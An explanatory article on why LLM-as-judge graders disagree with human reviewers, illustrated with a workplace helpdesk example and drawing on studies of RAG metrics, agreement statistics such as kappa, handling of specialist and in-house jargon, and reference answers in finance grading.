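# Why language-model graders disagree with human reviewers about jargon and sensitive content

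## How a language model grades answers, and what it means to match human judgment

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or label another AI system's answers. Researchers and companies use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, while a judge can grade thousands of answers overnight and grade again after every change to the system. Before relying on the scores, careful developers compare a sample of them with human reviewers' verdicts. Disagreements are hardest to interpret when the answer contains jargon (words an outsider would not know or would misread) or sensitive content, such as private information about a colleague.

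Suppose an employee asks a company's internal helpdesk assistant how to replace a broken laptop. The assistant tells the employee to file a DSR and send it to Priya Nair, because Tom Hale is on medical leave. An LLM judge passes the answer because it is fluent, addresses the question and matches its sources, a hardware guide and a team calendar. A reviewer from the IT department fails it because DSR at this company means "desk-side repair", a form that does not cover replacements, and because the employee had no right to learn that Hale is ill. The judge could as easily fail an answer that the reviewer would pass. In privacy law, DSR commonly stands for "data subject request", a person's demand to see or delete the data an organisation holds about them, so a judge might fail a correct answer for sending a laptop problem to the privacy office. It might also fail a correct answer for naming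 an employee who is already listed in the staff directory.

The judge may lack publicly available knowledge, or it may lack information that only the workplace has, such as the company's glossary or its rules on who may see leave dates. The judge and the reviewer may also have the same facts but apply different standards. The verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened, and the first step in finding out is to check what information the judge was given.

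### What the judge receives and returns

A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) divides that prompt into a role, instructions, criteria and their definitions, reference material, the item to grade and the output format. Designers can omit much of this. The default scoring prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the question, the answer and an instruction to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The model then writes a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10.

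A rubric replaces that loose list with written criteria for each score. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), a study at the telecoms company Orange, had two human evaluators score answers using a five-point rubric. A 5 meant a factual and relevant answer with the right amount of detail, a 2 meant a factually incorrect answer, and a 1 meant an off-topic answer. Nothing in the rubric concerns disclosure, so a grader who followed it strictly could mark down the remark about Hale's medical leave only as unimportant detail.

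*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a judge used at Dell Technologies in a setting similar to the helpdesk example. For each reply from a technical-support assistant, the judge (GPT-4) receives the current query, the conversation so far, the subject and description of the support case, the retrieved documents, the reply itself and, where one exists, a reference answer already accepted as correct. It returns eight scores between 0 and 1 with brief reasons, and the system combines the scores into a weighted total. One score measures whether the reply reproduces commands, file paths and identifiers without corrupting them. The prompt forbids the judge to use outside knowledge.

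*Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It instructed its three judges (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to act as telecoms experts, decide mainly from their own domain knowledge and treat the reference answer only as a guide to meaning. Each returned "correct" or "incorrect" with one sentence of justification. Given an unexplained acronym that only one organisation defines, Dell's judge could look only for support in the case file, while the 5G judges would presumably rely on the acronym's public meaning.

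Both designs use single scoring, in which the judge marks one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. They also found that when GPT-4 saw two very similar answers in both orders, its choice stayed the same in only 65% of cases, so in later experiments they counted a win only when an answer won in both positions. Another drawback of pairwise comparison for workplace use is that the better answer may still be unacceptable, for example when both disclose Hale's illness.

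Either method can be used with or without a reference answer. When there is one, the judge mostly compares the graded answer with the reference. In reference-free grading, the judge has to rely on its training or on documents in the prompt to determine what is correct. This reliance matters most on questions the judge could not answer itself.

### Retrieval-augmented generation and its metrics

The helpdesk assistant in the example is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. It searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and places them in a language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for building systems this way. A model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to retain facts that rarely appear in the training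 data. Both problems apply to a company's internal documents. Brabant's system at Orange, for instance, searched 479 business documents on topics such as offers and customer relations and passed the five best passages to GPT-3.5.

A system that searches for documents and then writes an answer from them can fail at either step, and a single score does not show which one failed. Ragas, the open-source library that Es and colleagues introduced, therefore includes several metrics, most of which use a language model as judge.

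Faithfulness compares the answer with the retrieved documents. The judge first splits the answer into short statements, then decides whether the documents support each one. The score is F = |V| / |S|, the number of supported statements divided by the total number of statements. In an example from the Ragas library's documentation page *Faithfulness*, the document gives Einstein's birth as 14 March 1879 in Germany, while the answer gives the right country but the wrong date, 20 March. One of the two statements is supported, so F is 0.5. In another example on the page, the answer gives a date for "the first superbowl", while the document mentions only the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game". With GPT-4o mini as judge, the score is 1.0, although nothing in the document connects the two names. The judge has to supply that link from its training, and for jargon such as a company's own product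 code, the training data will usually contain no such link.

Answer relevance compares the answer only with the question. A language model writes several questions that the answer would fit (three by default), and the software converts these and the real question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the generated ones. Ragas' *Answer Relevancy* states that the score does not consider factual accuracy, so "File a DSR" could score well even if a DSR is the wrong form.

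Answer correctness compares the generated answer with a known correct answer, the reference. The judge sorts statements into those in both texts (true positives, TP), those only in the generated answer (false positives, FP) and those only in the reference (false negatives, FN). The factual part of the score is F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)). In the example from Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, the reference says Einstein was born in Germany in 1879 and the answer says he was born in Spain in 1879, which gives one statement of each kind and an F1 of 0.5. The final score is a weighted average of F1 and the overall similarity of the two texts.

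*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that an answer can be perfectly faithful to the wrong document. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) compared faithfulness with factual correctness. They ran 715 questions about telecoms standards through a RAG system at Ericsson, with the small model Mistral-7B both writing and judging the answers. When the search had found the right passage, faithfulness averaged 0.91 and factual correctness 0.77. When it had found a wrong one, faithfulness fell only to 0.71, while factual correctness fell to 0.24. Used together, the two metrics agreed fairly well with Ericsson's subject experts, who accepted 87% of the answers that scored above 0.7 on both.

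None of these formulas accounts for who is entitled to the information. The sentence about Hale's medical leave counts as faithful because it matches the team calendar, and it also counts as correct if whoever wrote the reference answer copied from that calendar.

### Percent agreement, kappa and correlation

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders reach the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but when most answers pass, a judge can score high without evaluating them at all. If reviewers pass 90 of 100 answers and the judge passes all 100, they agree on 90% of the answers, even though the judge caught none of the ten that the reviewers failed.

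Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept its overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. In the example, both graders would pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 1.00 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.00, so p_e is 0.90 and κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A judge that fails ten answers, five of which the reviewers also failed, has the same 90% agreement, with 85 shared passes and five shared failures. But p_e is now 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so κ is about 0.44.

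Raw agreement figures from real systems also need to be corrected for chance. Chhabra and colleagues report that when two experts at Dell checked 60 replies, the judge matched the majority human vote on whether identifiers were intact 91% of the time. Average scores on that metric were between 0.93 and 0.96 in the main evaluation, so most replies probably had intact identifiers. If the judge and the experts had each passed 95% of the replies, they would have agreed 90.5% of the time by chance, and 91% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.05. The true kappa may well be higher, but it can't be calculated from the agreement percentage alone.

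In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen models mark trivia answers against reference answers. Some models that agreed with people more than 90% of the time still gave a system a total score over 10 points away from the human one. Because Cohen's kappa has known theoretical faults, the researchers corrected for chance agreement with Scott's pi, a close relative that estimates chance from the two graders' pooled pass rates. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59.

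Agreement also depends on the rating scale. In *RECITE* (2026), ten domain experts and a GPT-4o judge rated revised eligibility criteria. For ratings from 0 to 4, their agreement was 0.69 by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. For a plain acceptable-or-not verdict, kappa was 0.29, with a very wide spread. A helpdesk that releases or blocks answers needs the second kind of verdict, so the higher figure would be a poor guide for it.

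Correlation measures how closely two graders' scores rise and fall together, from 1 (a perfect positive linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (a perfect negative one). A constant difference in severity does not affect it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the judge scored answers about half a point lower than the human team on a five-point scale, but the ranking of the fifteen models held. Such a judge is good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether an answer meets a fixed standard. High correlation can also mislead when it reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than the quality of the answers. Brabant imagines a metric that measures only how hard each question is. Because easy questions tend to get better answers, the metric would correlate with human scores even though it would give every competing system the same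 mark.

### The human ceiling

Qualified people also disagree with each other. Their level of agreement, called the human ceiling, is the usual yardstick for a judge, and the claim that judges reach it goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions on tasks such as writing, roleplay, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and collected about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Correcting for the paper's chance levels of 50% and 33% gives GPT-4 a score of roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the agreement also came from easy comparisons, since it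 ranged from 70% for systems of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The votes recorded general chat preferences. None of the questions depended on the vocabulary of one workplace, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety.

Later studies have compared model and human judgments of specialist work. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion of a rubric. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without seeing the names of the systems that produced them.

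| Study | Judge | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Percent agreement, no ties | 85% | 81% |
| *PRBench*, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *RECITE*, 2026 | GPT-4o | Weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.82 |
| *InsightPro*, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The choice of judge matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.54 on the *PRBench* tasks, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.43 on the research ideas. Even GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts on one of six dimensions, soundness, where the experts agreed with each other least.

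Comparing a model judge with human graders is fair only if both do the same task and work independently. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gave both the same task. Three expert annotators graded each of 1,994 RAG answers against a known correct answer, using the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as the judges. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the judge agreed with crowd workers more (kappa 0.63) than the workers agreed with each other (0.56). However, the workers could see the judge's textual evidence as they labelled, which may have drawn them towards its verdicts.

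Calling the agreement between experts a "ceiling" is also slightly misleading. Brabant treats the correlation of 0.85 between the two evaluators at Orange as an estimate of the best an automatic metric could do. But if each expert's score is a shared consensus plus independent error of the same size, and two experts correlate at r, a judge that reproduced the consensus exactly would correlate with either of them at √r. For the 0.57 in *InsightPro*, that is about 0.75. A judge at 0.59 therefore agrees with an expert about as well as another expert would, and could still improve.

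When human annotators barely agree with one another, a judge's poor result is hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human-rights cases, found that scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average score of three human annotators. But the annotators' own agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.09, on a coefficient where zero means chance-level agreement, as it does for kappa. The judges may have missed what the annotators saw, or the annotators may have had little shared opinion to match.

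When a language-model judge and human reviewers disagree, either side may be wrong. Even reviewers who agree with each other may share a mistake if they had the same training. Zheng and colleagues showed voters GPT-4's reasoning in cases where the model had disagreed with them. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A fluent explanation may have swayed some of them, but probably not all of them. Chehbouni and colleagues count agreement with a chosen standard as only one aspect of a judge's validity. Average agreement can also hide poor agreement on the few answers that contain in-house terms.

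Settling the laptop case requires evidence beyond the two verdicts. The company's glossary would show what DSR means, and its personnel policy would show who may be told about Hale's leave. If the glossary showed that the form covers replacements, the judge would have been right about the form and the reviewer wrong, but the answer would still have disclosed the illness.

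## What a judge does with terms it does not know

Most jargon can be looked up in a textbook, a published standard or on the web. DSR is one of the few terms that need a company glossary. An LLM judge learned its vocabulary from whatever text its developer could collect, so where a term is defined matters more than how strange it looks.

### Three kinds of jargon

Public technical terms have definitions in published work, although few people outside the field know them. For example, "percutaneous nephrolithotomy" is an operation that removes kidney stones through a small cut in the back. A lay reader at least notices that the phrase needs looking up.

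Some ordinary words have a special professional sense that is easy to miss. *TermJudge* (2026), which introduces a tool for grading how translation systems handle specialised vocabulary, gives the example of "retrieval" in a talk about language technology, where it means searching a collection of documents. The expected French term is *recherche*. One system instead wrote *récupération*, a general word for getting something back, and most French speakers would probably not notice the mistake.

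In-house terms are defined only inside one organisation. They include product codes, project names, nicknames for internal tools, and abbreviations such as DSR for "desk-side repair". They can look like a meaningless string, an ordinary word, or a public abbreviation that means something else. DSR is troublesome for the last of these reasons.

As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes with public technical terms and with words that have a special professional sense. A language model learns what a word means from the contexts in which it appears, and textbooks, journals and technical standards contain many examples of both. In an article about search engines, the words around "retrieval" show which sense applies. Progress will be slower for terms that appear in few documents, and a model cannot know a term coined after its training ended.

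In-house terms are different because their definitions are in an internal wiki or known only to colleagues, and the model's developer had access to neither. A stronger model may guess the meaning better from the surrounding text, but it still has to guess. An organisation can train a model on its own documents, or it can put the definitions in the prompt, as researchers have tried with glossaries for judges of drilling reports. If it does neither, switching to the newest model is unlikely to end disagreements over these terms.

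### How an unfamiliar term leads to a wrong verdict

To grade a sentence that contains jargon, a judge has to recognise that a word is a technical term, decide what it means, check the answer against that meaning and score the result. A typical grading prompt requires a score even when the judge doesn't know the term, and includes no way to report that a word was unfamiliar.

The judge may therefore guess a meaning and grade as if the guess were right. A judge that takes DSR for a privacy request will reject a correct answer, while one that reads it as "device service request" will accept an answer that sends the employee to the wrong form. There is some evidence that the second error is common in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026. It describes work by Dai and colleagues on predicting diagnosis codes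 from hospital records, in which the judges misinterpreted terminology in the prompt and confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones. Overall, these errors made the tested models look better than they were.

The judge may instead treat the term as a fault. It may misread an internal acronym as a typo, or lower the clarity score because a general reader could not follow the sentence. This is a false reject if the intended readers all use the acronym daily, but the lower score may be deserved if the text is for customers. Experts themselves often dislike jargon in advice to clients.

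Many older terminology metrics make a cruder version of the same mistake by counting a translation as wrong whenever it differs from the glossary. In one document that *TermJudge* discusses, the glossary gives *thérapeutique* for "treatment", while the translation uses *traitement* throughout. Such a metric would mark every occurrence as a failure, although *traitement* is correct. *TermJudge* avoids this by sending each mismatch to an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which decides whether the translation is an error or a legitimate variant.

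The judge's weakness is that it accepts fluent but wrong terms. To test it, the researchers had it check every term in ten geoscience articles machine-translated from English into French, including terms that matched the glossary. Human annotators had already labelled the 3,373 occurrences. GPT-4.1 mini missed 398 of the 1,019 errors, a false-accept rate of 39%. The reported precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 360 of the 2,354 acceptable occurrences, a false-reject rate of about 15%.

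Most of the errors the judge missed had little to do with the choice of term. In 159 cases the fault was in the grammar around the term, and in 82 the translation was inconsistent with the rest of the document. The judge caught 215 of the 227 errors in which the translation altered the content by leaving something out, adding something or becoming unintelligible. It caught only 25 of the 65 in which the system invented a literal translation that French specialists do not use. Invented terms are harder to catch than visibly wrong text because they can fit the sentence well even though nobody in the field uses them.

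One of the 40 that the judge accepted was "rate and state friction", a description of how friction changes as surfaces slide. The system had translated it word for word as *friction à taux et état*. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote that the phrase was an established French term. A developer who relied on that explanation to check the verdict would have become more confident in a mistake. The judge made this mistake even though its prompt contained the preceding text and the concept's glossary entry where one was available.

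GPT-4.1 mini is a small model that the researchers chose partly for its low cost. French geological terms are public, so a larger or newer judge would probably catch more of the invented terms. The judge's accuracy was 79% for terms that a document used several times in the same form and 66% for terms that it used once. This finding is more worrying for in-house terms, because repetition lets a judge compare uses, and a helpdesk answer may mention a form's name only once. Terms that occur once may also be harder in other ways.

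Finally, the judge may fall back on length and style. Li and colleagues report that medical judges have rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, mistaken clear organisation for completeness, and taken an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. These habits produce false accepts for polished answers and can produce false rejects for terse ones, such as a technician's six-word reply that contains the correct product code. A judge plausibly relies more on presentation when it cannot follow the content, but the evidence in the review comes from medical evaluation generally. Establishing the connection would require varying the familiarity of the terms while holding the writing constant.

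False accepts are harder for a helpdesk to notice than false rejections. An employee who never receives a correct answer may complain, and a reviewer who checks the rejected answers will soon find the misunderstood acronym. An answer that confidently names the wrong form passes and is sent to the employee, so a review of rejected answers won't catch it.

### Unexplained group language in interviews

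*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) provides evidence about a more recent judge, although its main question was which qualities of an interview reply make it useful to researchers. The study used a language model to rate almost 17,000 replies from 343 interviews across 14 projects, whose participants included Marines, firefighters, hospice staff and pharmacists. Before relying on the ratings, Ivey, Field and Xiao checked two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against people.

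The check used 100 excerpts from five of the projects. Three annotators rated each excerpt on eight measures, which gives 2,400 human ratings. Seven measures, including clarity, specificity and relevance to the interviewer's question, ran from 1 to 3. The eighth was an estimate, from 1 to 5, of how much the reply had contributed to the project's published findings. The annotators and the judges received essentially the same material: the excerpt, the one before it, and a sentence or two about the project, with no glossary.

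Ivey and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Averaged over the eight measures, alpha with the median human rating was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.70.

However, GPT-5.4 was not necessarily better than an annotator. It was compared with the median of three ratings, which is steadier than one person's rating and so easier to agree with, while the annotators were compared with each other. The researchers had also balanced the sample so that each rating was equally common, and chance-corrected coefficients tend to be higher on such a sample than on one where most replies get the same rating. Two rewordings of the prompts lowered GPT-5.4's average to 0.71 and 0.67, so the wording could matter about as much as the choice of model.

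On six of the eight measures, GPT-5.4 matched the median rating at least as well as the annotators matched each other. Its largest shortfall was on "self-reportedness", or how well a reply stands on its own without further context, where alpha was 0.68 for the judge and 0.75 for the annotators. An unexplained acronym affects this quality, so we would expect a shortfall here if jargon were causing trouble, but a gap of that size on 100 excerpts is weak evidence.

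For each of the eight measures, the researchers then took the five excerpts on which the human and GPT-5.4 ratings differed most, 40 cases in all, and looked for common features. In 19 of them, the participant had used language specific to a culture or setting without explaining it, as when Marines talked about "EPWs". In ten, the participant had given a short confirmation such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really."

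Finding unexplained group language in 19 of the judge's 40 worst errors doesn't establish that it caused them, because there is no matching figure for the other excerpts. If 45% of all the excerpts contained such language, we would expect it in 18 of any 40 by chance, and 19 would be unremarkable. If the proportion were 10%, we would expect only four, and 19 would be far too many to put down to chance. Interviews with Marines and hospital staff could easily be full of such language. The 40 cases may also involve fewer than 40 excerpts, since a single puzzling reply could be among the worst five on several measures.

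The direction of the errors is also uncertain. For the short replies, Ivey and colleagues report that the judge gave lower ratings than people did on most measures. This suggests a bias against brevity, which would cause false rejects in pass-or-fail grading. They report no direction for the group language. The judge may have marked the Marines down for being unclear, or it may have interpreted their language more accurately than the annotators did.

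The disagreement may have arisen because the human annotators did not know the term. EPW is the US military's abbreviation for "enemy prisoner of war", and it appears in many public documents, so GPT-5.4 very probably knew it. The annotators were graduate students with experience of analysing interviews. They were qualified to assess interview replies but presumably had no special knowledge of military language. If a student did not understand "EPWs" but the judge did, they would disagree about the reply's clarity. Replacing "EPWs" with "enemy prisoners of war" and leaving the rest of the reply unchanged would help to separate the explanations by showing whose ratings change.

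### Telecoms and medicine

Telecoms standards are full of public technical terms, which made them an early test of automatic grading. In 2024, Roychowdhury and colleagues at Ericsson used Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 as judges. Both are now far behind current models, so the results are best read as history. Scores from the Ragas library had conflicted with those of the researchers' subject experts, and the library did not show why, so they modified it to save the output of every intermediate step and went through the results by hand.

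Much of the researchers' difficulty in interpreting the scores came from the formulas and had little to do with vocabulary. Context relevance, for example, is the share of sentences in the retrieved passage that the judge considers useful for the question, so a long passage can score low even if it contains the one sentence that answers the question. In a worked example about charging for network services, the answer was right and faithful to its source, but context relevance was 0.018. The researchers could not say whether a higher value was better or form an intuition about what a given value meant.

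Another problem with answer relevance and answer similarity is that their typical scores depend on the embedding model, because both metrics use cosine similarity between embeddings. When the search had found the right passage, answer relevance averaged 0.78 with one general-purpose embedding model and 0.90 with another. After the researchers adapted the first model to telecoms text, it found the right passage slightly more often, but average answer relevance fell to 0.55. Average faithfulness, as judged by Mistral-7B, stayed the same throughout. A pass mark of 0.7 for answer relevance would have failed a large share of the answers after the adaptation, even though the search had improved.

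Other examples do involve the field's wording. The system was asked what CAMEL Phase 3 (part of a standard for mobile network services) is a prerequisite for, and its answer, "MSP Phase 2", agreed with the reference answer. The judge gave it a faithfulness score of 0, explaining that the source said only that MSP Phase 2 uses certain features of CAMEL Phase 3, which need not make CAMEL Phase 3 a prerequisite. The expert who wrote the reference answer evidently read this dependence as a prerequisite, while the judge applied the everyday distinction between using something and requiring it. The human evaluator commented that the judge had overcomplicated the matter.

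In another case, the system wrote that a notification "includes" the activation of a broadcast channel. When the judge split the answer into statements for checking, it changed the word to "triggers". It then correctly found no support for the altered statement and gave the original answer a 0, although that answer also agreed with the reference. In the standard, "includes" means that an event belongs to a category and "triggers" means that one event causes another, but the two verbs may look interchangeable to someone who doesn't know the standard. Both cases are false rejects on faithfulness, and nobody could have seen how they arose without the intermediate output.

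Despite such cases, low scores were nearly as reliable as high ones. When an answer from Mistral-7B scored below 0.3 on both faithfulness and factual correctness, the experts agreed that it was wrong 84% of the time, and the other 16% were false rejects.

Medical studies of newer judges give some reason to doubt that better models will master public terms. Li and colleagues found 13 studies that reported raw agreement between judges and medical experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement, in a study by Remaki and colleagues of entity linking, which matches phrases in medical texts to entries in a standard vocabulary. The judge had to decide whether a proposed match was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. For the phrase "type 2 diabetes", for example, the entry "diabetes" is too broad. GPT-5.2 can surely define diabetes, but the task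 also requires identifying exactly what each entry covers and applying those limits as strictly as the experts do.

The review also describes work by Laskar and colleagues on extracting relations between biomedical entities, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Even judges that the researchers had adapted to the field had trouble with ambiguous terminology and with connections that the text only implied. In a third study, by Shawon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, but the kappa fell to 0.24 when the concepts had been perturbed. Kappa alone doesn't distinguish false accepts from false rejects, but the size of the drop suggests that the judge was much better at validating concepts in their expected form.

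Li and colleagues conclude that a model can be fluent in medical language without being competent in clinical meaning. The conclusion is reasonable, but we can't call the 66% result poor without knowing how often human experts agree with each other. They may well disagree about whether a match is correct or slightly too broad. Models newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 may also do better, since medical terms and their official definitions are public.

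### Translation metrics in unfamiliar fields

Researchers in machine translation have studied unfamiliar vocabulary for longer, because they have relied on trained metrics for years. These metrics, of which COMET is the best known, start from a language model trained on ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune the model on thousands of human quality judgments to predict the score a person would give. Most of the judgments come from WMT, an annual competition that has tended to reuse the same subject areas, such as news. The organisers of its metrics contest called the trained metrics robust to different domains.

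*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim on biomedical abstracts. Linguists with medical experience supplied about 25,000 judgments of translations in 11 language directions. Because correlations from different collections of text are hard to compare, the researchers measured how much each newer metric improved on a baseline of word-overlap metrics. For trained metrics, the improvement was substantially smaller on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes there was none. This gap between domains was absent for metrics that compare embeddings without training on human judgments, but very large for metrics that prompt a large language model, the direct predecessors of today's LLM judges. The researchers could not explain the large gap because the models' developers had not published what they were trained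 on.

Their follow-up experiments help to show whether COMET lacked knowledge of biomedical terms or was applying a grading standard learned from other kinds of text. They gave the language model underneath COMET more biomedical text to learn from, which should have improved its grasp of the vocabulary. This improved BERTScore, a metric built on the same model without training on human judgments, but not COMET. When they instead added human judgments of biomedical translations to COMET's training, its correlation with people rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000. COMET's trouble therefore seems to have come mainly from the kind of grading it had learned, and less from unfamiliar words. Biomedical translations called for different grading because 52% of their errors were major or critical, compared with 26% major errors in the WMT data.

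Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one unfamiliar field and that their method assumes word-overlap metrics work equally well everywhere. Despite its losses, COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical text in absolute terms.

Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, also object that earlier comparisons changed the translation systems or the annotators along with the subject, so a difference between fields might have come from the annotators. They kept the same six systems, and the same annotators within each of three language pairs, and collected 18,800 annotations of news and two technical fields. The metrics looked robust at first, with agreement of up to 0.69 on individual segments, but most of that robustness disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation between the human labels. Averaging several people's annotations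 raised human agreement by up to 0.11. On chemical texts, people then agreed with each other at 0.96, while the metrics reached only 0.78 to 0.83. The raw scores had hidden this gap because noisy labels made human agreement look lower. The researchers recommend comparing a metric with human agreement in the same field, which applies directly to LLM judges too.

A metric can also miss an improvement in terminology. In the experiments for *TermJudge*, four models translated conference talks about language technology, with and without the correct technical terms in their prompts. Supplying the terms cut the share of term occurrences translated wrongly from 18.6% to 9.3%, by GPT-4.1 mini's count. But CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, scored the translations made without the terms higher in 11 of 16 comparisons.

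Informal language causes similar trouble. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) instructed translation systems to suit a particular audience and purpose. An LLM judge scored the resulting translations higher, while XCOMET, another trained metric, scored them lower. The two disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social media, and in about 10% on more formal texts such as how-to guides. The researchers saw XCOMET mark down translations that were better but more casual, although the reference translations were rather formal and may have contributed to the penalty. An office might see similar false rejects if its judge expected formal prose and its staff wrote in abbreviations.

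Memes come closest to in-house terms because their meaning depends on what a group already shares. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared several ways of translating memes in Russian subtitles into English. A human evaluator favoured translations made using an analysis of the passage's meaning. Three neural metrics tended to rank those translations among the worst and to rank unaided translations, which stayed closer to the Russian wording, among the best. They worked without a reference translation, so nothing in their input explained the memes. An LLM judge did not follow the human ranking either, but the comparison is less fair to it because it scored the whole text while the evaluator scored only the memes.

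## Grading questions the judge cannot answer itself

A common argument for LLM judges is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. If most grading worked like this, a judge could reliably grade answers it could never have written.

A grader can check the multiplication from the answer alone. To check "File a DSR", a grader has to know which form the company uses for a broken laptop, and a grader who knows that could have answered the question. Checking a bare statement of fact is about as hard as answering the question unless somebody supplies the fact. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research problems whose solutions were simple to verify but difficult to guess. Verification was simple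 because the physicists had already worked out the solutions, which takes a leading expert up to about a day for a typical problem.

### Finance questions with and without a correct answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) measures how much a judge's grading depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, in 80 two-part conversations, and a full reference answer to each. One question is how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a set of accounts under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set Zheng and colleagues had used, and collected 1,200 answers from six models.

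Three people graded every answer. For the 960 finance answers, the graders were the professionals who had written the questions. They could see the reference and look things up, but could not consult a chatbot. They had to fail an answer if any part was wrong. For 14% of the answers they reached no consensus or were mostly unsure, and the researchers excluded these as ambiguous. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of correctness, but it removes the cases experts find hardest, so agreement in everyday use would probably be lower.

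Five of the six models then served as judges. They either marked single answers as correct or incorrect, or chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Each judge worked without a reference answer, with one it had written itself, and with the human one. People had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had missed. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the experts and GPT-4o, which had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, more than any other judge.

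| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Pairs, questions it got right | Pairs, questions it missed | Single answers, questions it got right | Single answers, questions it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its pairwise kappa fell from 0.86 on questions it had got right to 0.16 on those it had missed. The missed questions are presumably harder, which could also lower agreement. But when GPT-4o had the correct human reference to compare answers with, its kappa on the same missed questions was 0.83, so difficulty can explain only a little of the fall.

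Telling a judge to solve the problem before grading helped on questions that GPT-4o could solve. On the others, the judge wrote a wrong answer and graded against it. It is less clear whether this was worse than having no reference. GPT-4o's drop from 0.30 to 0.16 is close to the margin of error, and in single grading two of the smaller judges did slightly better with their own wrong answers than with no reference. None of the five judges improved in pairwise grading.

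The other judges also improved with human references. On the questions each had missed, Llama 3.3 70B's pairwise kappa rose from 0.39 without a reference to 0.92 with one, and the much smaller Phi-4's rose from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.75. Krumdick and colleagues point out that a small judge with a human reference, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, can grade better than GPT-4o without one. A company with a limited budget may therefore gain more from paying an expert to write references than from paying for a larger judge.

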